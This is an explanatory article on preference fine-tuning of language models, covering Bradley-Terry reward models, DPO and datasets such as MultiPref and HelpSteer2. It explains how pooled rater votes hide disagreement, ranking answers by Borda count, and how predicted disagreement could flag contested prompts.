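# Using predicted rater disagreement to flag contested prompts during fine-tuning

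## How preference fine-tuning works and where rater disagreement enters

In preference fine-tuning, developers use people's judgments of a language model's answers to change how it answers. This stage follows pre-training, where the model learns to continue text, and usually a round of supervised training on example answers, which teaches it to respond to questions. Developers rely on human raters to judge qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted. Raters often disagree, and the standard pipeline discards most of that disagreement. Some researchers now train models to predict it, so that developers can flag the prompts on which raters would disagree and handle those prompts differently.

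### From prompts to a fine-tuned model

Many pipelines follow the recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors and gathered prompts, most of which customers had typed into its test interface. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Models then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer the rater prefers. OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number for the answer's quality. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the policy model (the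 language model under training) wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters take no part in that last step. Their judgments reach the policy model only through the reward model's score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences were mostly those of their own labelers and researchers, and they left open how such models perform where people disagree about the right behaviour.

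Choices between two answers become scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, the basis of the most common kind of reward model according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the gap matters. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. When A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a label that contradicts the current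 scores moves them more than a label that agrees with them.

Developers then use the preferences in one of several ways. Reinforcement learning, as at OpenAI, maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL term measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

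Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes $\beta \log \left(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$ as the score of an answer, puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the policy model directly on the preference pairs. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight. The size of the update from a pair still depends on how badly the model currently ranks the two answers, but not on how many raters supported the label.

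Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It does not change the policy model.

The fine-tuning method determines where a developer can use predicted disagreement. In reinforcement learning, the prediction can be used to adjust the reward for each new answer. In best-of-N selection, it can change which answer is selected. DPO has no reward model in the loop, so a developer who wants to treat some pairs differently has to find them before training starts or run a second model during training.

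### What one label keeps of four votes

In an invented example, four raters judge each of three pairs of answers, A and B. They can call a tie or say that one answer is slightly or significantly better. A slight preference for A scores +1 and a significant one +2, a tie scores 0, and a slight preference for B scores −1 and a significant one −2.

| Prompt and answers | Votes | Mean | Standard deviation | Majority label |
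|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: A gives Canberra, B gives Sydney | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Joke about a religion: A tells one, B declines | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Five miles in kilometres: same figure, different wording | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

For the Canberra pair, the majority label records which response the raters preferred, which is the most important information. It omits how strongly they preferred it and that they all agreed, so a 3–1 vote in which one rater strongly disagreed would get the same label.

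The joke pair has no majority, so the pipeline needs a rule for it. If the rule picks a winner at random, the pair looks exactly like the Canberra pair in training, and two strong objections are lost. If the rule records a tie, the pair looks like the kilometres pair, whose raters had no preference. Averaging the votes doesn't separate these two pairs either, because both have a mean of zero. Of the two summary numbers in the table, only the standard deviation distinguishes the joke pair from both of the others. It is a simple measure of spread, meaning how widely judgments vary across raters.

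The data can record raters' indifference on the kilometres pair only if the format allows ties, and often it doesn't by the time training starts. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an early eight-point scale without ties, which its users reduced to a binary signal before training the reward model. A binary label records indifference as a preference. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, insist on distinguishing indifference from conflict, because raters who all choose "tie" agree with each other.

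Splits like the one over the joke are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters using the voting options above. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better, as with the joke.

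Most pipelines collect only one vote per comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of training on human comparisons, usually gathered a single label for each so that it could cover more comparisons. A single vote on the joke pair looks as decisive as one on the Canberra pair, even though the result for the joke pair depends on which rater happened to get the task.

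### Disagreement, error and model uncertainty

A good reason to aggregate labels is that raters make mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label of three raters raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every disagreement came from a rater's mistake, majority voting would be the right way to handle it.

Rater error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions, clicking the wrong button or not making an effort. Xu and colleagues recommend reducing it through better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface. Rater disagreement occurs when competent, attentive people judge the same item differently. Plank named this "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), and *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which even perfectly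 reliable and confident raters may label the same item differently.

Xu and colleagues cite an example in which 100 raters judged whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics do. Of the raters, 82 answered that it does, 17 that it is undetermined, and one that the two statements contradict each other. The 17 had a reason, since what is generally true of technology may not be true of electronics. The single answer of contradiction may be a mistake or an unusual but sincere reading, and the count doesn't show which.

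*VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate rater errors from genuine disagreement by collecting raters' explanations and having them validated, but it acknowledges that the field lacks both a theory and a workable procedure for doing this consistently. Discussion helps somewhat. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion probably corrected some oversights, though it also leads people to conform. A model trained on raw votes will therefore learn to predict a mixture of error and disagreement. Random slips mostly raise predicted disagreement by a constant amount, since nothing in the text predicts them. Mistakes that certain texts provoke, such as missing a subtle bug in a long program, are predictable and will look like disagreement.

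Model uncertainty is different from rater disagreement. It comes from limited training data and shrinks with more data, whereas asking a thousand more people about the religious joke would only give a more precise estimate of how opinion splits. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty as the variance among several networks that estimate the same value, and disagreement as the variation among several human ratings of the same item. A reward model trained on little contract law may be very uncertain about a clause that every lawyer would score alike.

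The evidence suggests that disagreement among models doesn't closely track disagreement among raters, so running several networks can't replace hiring several raters, even though it is cheaper. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human labels on datasets that had many labels per image. In one comparison, all eight agreed on 83.5% of the images, but human labels for those images ranged from unanimity to heavy disagreement. The correlation between model disagreement and human disagreement was only 0.315. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), which used 29 models and 11 indicators of difficulty, also found that model-based indicators and annotator disagreement behave differently. Labeling images differs from judging chat answers, but the image study's explanation applies to both. A model trained on one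 hard label per item gets no signal about ambiguity, and a majority-vote preference dataset provides only one such label per item. To predict rater disagreement, a model has to learn from several raters' judgments.

### Divisive answers and contested prompts

A reward model scores an answer to a given prompt, so any spread in scores it predicts applies to that answer. But developers often want to make decisions about the prompt itself, such as whether it needs a special rule or should be in the training set.

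A contested prompt is one whose plausible answers tend to split raters, but a prompt that isn't contested can still draw a divisive answer. Two MultiPref examples in Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference. In one, a user wants recipes for five blue cocktails, and raters split between an answer that goes straight to the ingredients and one that opens with a friendly introduction. Blue cocktails aren't controversial, and a different answer might well please everyone. In the other, a user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, and raters split between a flat no and an answer that calls the question open. It is harder to think of an answer that would satisfy both groups, so this prompt is plausibly contested. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at more than one answer, which Zhang and colleagues do by averaging predicted divisiveness over answers from five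 language models.

Raters can agree on which of two answers is better even when their scores for each answer vary widely. Suppose two strict raters give answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, while two lenient raters give them a 5 and a 4. Each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, yet all four raters prefer A. Some of the spread in absolute ratings comes from differences in how people use the scale.

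### From prediction to action

Collecting four votes on everything would be expensive, and no votes exist for the answers that the policy model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers can instead predict how much raters would disagree. A reward model that outputs a distribution of scores gives a predicted spread for each answer. The developer flags a prompt or pair when the predicted spread exceeds a threshold, and then has four main options for handling it.

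The training process can subtract a penalty from the reward for divisive answers, which steers the policy model toward answers that fewer raters would reject. The developer can leave flagged comparisons out of the training data or give them less weight. The policy model can learn to respond to a flagged prompt with a hedged answer, a clarifying question or several perspectives. The developer can also apply written rules to the case, such as refusing whenever anyone would consider compliance unsafe.

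## What raters disagree about

Raters disagree far more often about the length and layout of an answer, or about what an unclear request meant, than about religion, politics or morality. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously released only as merged labels, and worked out by hand why raters had disagreed.

### How far raters diverged

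Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's raters had scored each answer separately, so the researchers derived preferences from the scores, treating a one-point gap as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

Weighted kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two votes, so on MultiPref's five-step scale, a disagreement between raters who significantly prefer opposite answers counts sixteen times as heavily as a disagreement of one step. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so one rater's vote helps only a little in predicting another's.

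MultiPref collected more votes on most pairs, used a different scale and had riskier prompts, some from a dataset Anthropic built to train models to be harmless. Because of these differences, the figures don't show that MultiPref's raters were a more divided group.

### Ten causes

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes while reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three authors then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could give a pair more than one cause. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here counted partly overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62. The three labellers thus disagreed quite often about the causes, and the shares below are rough because the samples are small.

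| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes itself as a server, the other imitates a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different poems | 14% | 22% |
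| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat: one explanation brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, the other stays simpler | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Physically disciplining a pet: one answer rejects the idea, the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Garbled arithmetic: one answer says it can't evaluate the expression, the other offers a reading | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government: one answer refuses, the other engages | 5% | 4% |
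| Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged: two ways of rejecting the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A question about an algorithm in number theory: the answers name different algorithms | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and different readings of an unclear request influence more than 75% of disagreements.

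Raters split over whether to comply much less often than over length. If the sample is representative, about 1,500 of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs involve a split over length and about 200 a split between complying and refusing. Refusals account for more of MultiPref's disagreement once disputes over how to refuse are included, but the HelpSteer2 sample had no such disputes and none over safety. HelpSteer2's prompts probably explain this. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) took over 95% of them from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations, and asked raters to flag unsafe content. A service whose users often ask about medicine or elections would presumably see a different mix of disagreements.

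A prompt flagged for disagreement is therefore not necessarily about a moral or political controversy. If a developer sent every flagged prompt to a team that writes rules on sensitive topics, the team would mostly get questions like the ones about necklaces and hot pots. The developer would first need to pick out the sensitive prompts, for example by sorting flagged prompts by cause. Many style disputes also come from divisive answers to prompts that aren't contested. For example, a 150-word answer to the necklace question might satisfy both camps.

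Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss or consider unimportant. No category covers raters who weren't paying attention, so a misclick on the necklace pair would look like a disagreement about length.

### Careless raters and real differences

Researchers can check for carelessness by tracking what raters read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had raters uncover it with the mouse, recording which words each rater looked at and for how long. Three raters judged each pair, and their agreement was low (alpha of 0.25).

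Raters who disagreed covered about the same share of the words as raters who agreed (57% against 58%) and read about 7% more slowly, which suggests that careless reading did not cause most disagreement. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, though raters who agreed were more likely to have returned to an earlier passage.

This pattern looks more like raters struggling to decide than raters rushing. It also suggests that some splits are near-ties, in which a rater had almost no preference and could have chosen either answer. The differences are small, though, and slow reading may only mean that a pair was hard. The researchers had also excluded the most careless judgments, in which a rater had read under 10% of the words. In the remaining judgments, raters often skipped the end of an answer, especially one they rejected, so only some of them may have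 seen a mistake in the last paragraph.

Asking raters for their reasons gives more direct evidence of what they disagree about. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysian participants 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers, marking every answer as acceptable or not and briefly explaining why. They could accept any number of answers, and accepted more than one in 70% of cases. The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to show how a question can have more than one reasonable answer. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963.

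The main result is that 79% of the prompts had at least two answers that a majority accepted, and a pipeline that keeps a single winner would discard all but one of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had done so at random, each answer would have had a 72% chance of getting at least two of three votes, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted many answers tended to pick less popular ones and found no sign of it, but they would also expect to find none if participants accepted answers at random.

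The written explanations are more persuasive. On a prompt about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life. Two of them also accepted an answer that set out the tension between national identity and business communication, and valued it for doing so. A forced choice between these answers could have split the votes of people who were content with either. Preference votes alone don't distinguish this from a split in which each side finds the other's answer unacceptable, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do about a flagged prompt.

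### What makes disagreement visible

The amount of disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on how its creators collected and cleaned the votes. The number of raters is the simplest factor. If a share $p$ of the population prefers answer A and everyone else prefers B, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen raters all vote the same way is

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^n + (1-p)^n$$

If a population splits 80–20 on a pair of responses, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 52% of the time, four raters 41% and five raters 33%. Even if the population splits evenly, three raters will all agree 25% of the time. HelpSteer2 started with three raters for each sample and added two more only if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, so samples on which the first three agreed by chance got no more ratings.

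The definition of disagreement can matter even more. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, report disagreement in 85% of cases, far above the rates for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They had an average of 3.1 people rate each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and counted any difference between ratings as disagreement. By that definition, three people who all hesitate between 4 and 5 and pick one at random will disagree 75% of the time. The material was also unusually provocative, since the prompts dealt with gender and the answers came from a model without safety training.

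Rating scales can hide preferences or record ones that raters don't have. For its HelpSteer2 dataset, NVIDIA had raters score two answers separately and then compare them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score. The comparison had no option for a tie, because NVIDIA wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. In 22% of samples the votes nearly cancelled out, as when two raters found one answer slightly better and a third found the other slightly better. Some of those raters may have had no preference, in which case the format recorded their indifference as disagreement.

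Coarser scales may also provide less information for training. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same toxicity ratings, using either the original five-point scale or a two-point version. The five-point version lowered toxicity by 22% more. But reducing the scale meant dropping the neutral ratings, so the two-point version had less data, which may explain part of the gap.

Groups of raters can also use the same scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that raters from one company, Scale AI, most often called an answer "better", while those from another, Translated, mostly chose slight preferences and ties. They suggest that the companies trained their raters differently or that Translated's prompts, which came from ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI's raters had given mostly mild judgments on the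 earlier HelpSteer2 comparisons, and in the new dataset they also gave strong judgments on coding prompts from ShareGPT. If divergence is defined by the difference between slight and significant preferences, one group will show more of it than another with the same opinions.

Instructions can settle a dispute in advance. For coding answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA told raters to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Programmers differ on how much to comment, but raters who follow the instruction have less room to disagree. While collecting HelpSteer2, NVIDIA clarified how its guidelines applied to unclear cases, kept only the three most similar of up to five votes, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The increase reflects all these changes, so it doesn't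 show how much the clearer instructions contributed. Removing raters for low agreement also excludes careful people with unusual views along with careless ones.

Finally, dataset creators often delete the data on which raters disagree most. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA removed about 10% of samples because raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, which brought kappa to 0.791. Across all stages of filtering, it discarded about half of the annotations. NVIDIA filtered the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference in a similar way. If four raters voted −3, −1, +2 and +3, it would keep the three closest votes, find that they still spanned four points, and drop the pair. It would also have dropped the religious joke from the earlier example, which had two strong votes on each side. This filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and also dropping pairs whose average vote rounded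 to zero raised it to 0.878.

The kappa of 0.878 shows near-consensus only among the pairs that remained after a filter removed those with large rater disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such disagreement can come from subjectivity as well as from misunderstanding. The filter is sensible for a reward model that outputs one score, and NVIDIA used it again for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, partly on the grounds that large disagreement suggests an overly subjective task. But it removes the most useful examples for a model that predicts disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study these examples only because they used a version of HelpSteer2 that restored the deleted pairs.

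### Who the raters are

MultiPref's votes come from 189 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. HelpSteer2's come from about 1,000 US-based workers at Scale AI. All were fluent in English. The average MultiPref rater judged about 225 examples, three times as many as the average HelpSteer2 rater, so each person's habits influence MultiPref more. Neither dataset can show where its raters would disagree with other people.

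The choice of raters affects the judgments. Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated answers as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

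People within each group still disagreed a great deal. Alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Hiring only women would give a developer a different average from hiring only men, but would barely reduce disagreement. Knowing a rater's demographic group is therefore a poor substitute for having several votes.

The differences between groups also carried over into fine-tuned models. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Feedback from liberal participants led to more emotionally aware answers than feedback from conservative participants, and so did feedback from White participants compared with Black participants. When GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, the gaps were 3 to 5 percentage points. In each case, the group that judged the original answers more harshly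 produced the better-scoring model. This suggests the ratings contained real differences in standards as well as random error. The result held across seven models, but all seven learned from the same ratings, so it could still be specific to this sample.

Most preference datasets don't allow such comparisons because they don't record who cast each vote. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's preferences to information about them. According to Chua and colleagues, it covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), was designed for a related problem, that raters may be choosing between answers that are too alike. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the study behind it, 15,000 people in five countries varied much more in their preferences than 21 language models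 did. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same position, raters who hold opposite views may still agree on which is better written. The prompt will then look uncontested, no matter how many raters vote or how carefully the developer records who they are.

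## Why a single score hides disagreement

A standard reward model learns only from prompts, answers and labels, and it gives each answer a single score even when the labels conflict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, regardless of how much each win matters to the people who voted for it.

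### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't given to the reward model. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but hidden context also includes how the rater interprets the instructions, the day of the week, and lapses that lead the same person to choose differently on two occasions.

Context is hidden only if it can't be inferred from the text. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines judgments of which answer is more helpful with judgments of which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected the choice of criterion to be hidden context, but their models could infer it from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To create a real conflict, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

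In their formal model, answer $a$ has a utility $u(a,z)$ that depends on the hidden context $z$. A rater in context $z$ picks the answer with the higher utility, or chooses at random with equal probability if the two are tied. Averaging over all contexts gives $p(a,b)$, the share of votes that $a$ receives against $b$. Pooled comparisons contain only these shares, no matter how many votes a developer collects.

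### Ranking by Borda count

The Borda count of an answer is its average probability of being preferred to the answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The sum includes $a$ itself, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. Up to a change of scale, this is the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and a candidate earns one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

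The theorem is that after training, $a$ has a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. It assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, an answer that won every vote would have no best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the same result without the penalty.

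The reason is fairly simple. Training ends when no small change to any score would lower the loss. Leaving out the penalty, this means that every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\left(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\right) = \sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

where $\hat u$ is the trained score and $\sigma$ turns a gap between scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If $a$ met every other answer once, the left side would be its predicted number of wins and the right side its actual number. Now suppose that $a$ wins more often than $b$ but has a score no higher than $b$'s. The model would then predict that $a$ does no better than $b$ against any third answer, and no better than even against $b$ itself. Its predicted wins couldn't exceed $b$'s. But predicted wins equal actual wins, and $a$ has more of those, so its score must be higher.

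Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is an average of percentiles. It is the share of answers that each rater likes less than that answer, averaged across raters. A rater's top choice therefore counts the same whether the rater desperately needs it or only slightly prefers it to the others.

Known results about Borda voting apply here, including that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants answer A to win can vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better answer. This is probably a bigger risk with feedback from the public than with hired raters.

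Real training only approximates the theorem's conditions. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and need a reward function that generalises across prompts. Still, Siththaranjan and colleagues found the predicted ranking in a simulation. They numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Each answer below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for every rater. Each answer from 0.8 up had a utility of twice its number for half the raters and zero for the other half. Average utility therefore rises all the way to 1, but at 0.8, where the divisive answers begin, the Borda count falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The trained scores closely followed the Borda count.

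### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, who mostly come from high-income families, whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains

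$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$$

units, yet 80% of the votes go against showing it. If these are the only two answers, their Borda counts are 0.35 with the information and 0.65 without it. The Bradley-Terry scores that match the votes differ by 1.39 in favour of leaving it out. If the low-income students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, the votes and the scores would be the same.

The outcome would be the same if raters were less consistent. If each person voted according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own utilities, the high-income users would choose the grant information 27% of the time and the low-income users almost always, so it would still get only 42% of the votes.

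It is tempting to blame the majority here, but the two rankings can differ even when most raters prefer the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three answers:

| Answer | Utility to raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

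Response A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, and B gets 90% against C. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because of its large margin over C. The scores imply that 46% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do.

Some developers would be happy with B, since A is worth nothing to 40% of raters. The survey describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who sees only the scores can't tell that there was a choice to make.

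Pooled votes rank answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each one, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. For example, the departures might be random noise that affects every answer equally. The ranking can differ from average utility when some answers are more divisive than others.

### What comparisons can't recover

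Comparisons don't contain enough information to recover average utility, so a better training method wouldn't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, everyone gives answer A a utility of 0. In the first population, half of the people give answer B a utility of 3 and the rest give it −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half give B a utility of 1 and the rest give it −3, for an average of −1. B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the votes split evenly in both. Any method that learns only from votes will produce the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

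Numerical ratings contain the missing information, and a model trained by least squares to predict them converges on the average rating. This works only if one person's 4 means the same as another's, which is doubtful because some raters are stricter than others.

Asking the same person repeatedly might also help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this for ranking language models. Average utility can't be recovered if each user makes only one comparison, but repeated comparisons show how consistently a user prefers one model, and so how strongly. The method assumes that people with weak preferences choose inconsistently, so it would not distinguish a mild but settled dislike of reading about grants from a strong one.

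### Reward gaps on agreed and diverging pairs

Even if a reward model can't measure how much people care, it could still show disagreement by giving two answers similar scores when raters split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained models do this. They trained separate reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on majority labels and on every individual vote. They trained Bradley-Terry models for both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and for HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 scores raters gave.

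Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 500 held-out examples from each dataset, grouped by how the raters had voted. In agreed pairs, no rater rejected the majority's choice. In tied pairs, most raters called a tie. The comparison also included diverging pairs and a subset of substantially diverging pairs, in which each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it. For Bradley-Terry models, they measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer it scored higher, which can't be lower than 0.5. For regression models, they measured the difference between the two answers' scores.

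The models distinguished agreement from indifference. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79 on agreed pairs and 0.66 on tied pairs. But Zhang and colleagues report that the models' preferences on diverging pairs were about as strong as on agreed pairs, even after training on every vote.

They found a similar pattern in a separate test where an AI judge compared the answers and could declare a tie. The table shows the score gaps from the regression model trained on majority labels and the share of pairs in which the AI judge picked a winner.

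| Test | Agreed | Tied | Diverging | Substantially diverging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression model's score gap, HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| AI judge picks a winner, MultiPref | 73.1% | 42.6% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| AI judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 | 64.6% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the AI judge picked a winner as often when raters diverged as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, however, the regression model's score gap was smaller when raters diverged than when they agreed, about halfway between its gaps on tied and agreed pairs. Some preference on diverging pairs is justified, because a pair with a 3–1 vote can count as diverging and still have a favourite.

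The larger gap on substantially diverging pairs is harder to defend. A developer would want the model to be least decisive where raters had strong and opposite preferences, yet the gap was bigger there than on diverging pairs overall. This may be because answers that differ a lot, say in length, provoke strong votes in both directions and also get very different scores. A small gap is a poor sign of divergence, and single-score models did slightly worse than chance when Zhang and colleagues used it to detect diverging pairs.

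Larger models' predictions weren't obviously less confident. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a publicly available Bradley-Terry reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of being preferred of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

### Soft labels

The simplest repair is to replace the majority label with a soft label, the share of raters who preferred an answer. If $q$ is the share who preferred A, the loss on the pair becomes

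$$-\left[q\log P(A\succ B) + (1-q)\log P(B\succ A)\right]$$

If raters prefer response A to response B by 3–1, the soft label is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. If they split 2–2, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. With a majority label, training on the 3–1 pair would keep pushing the scores apart for as long as it continued.

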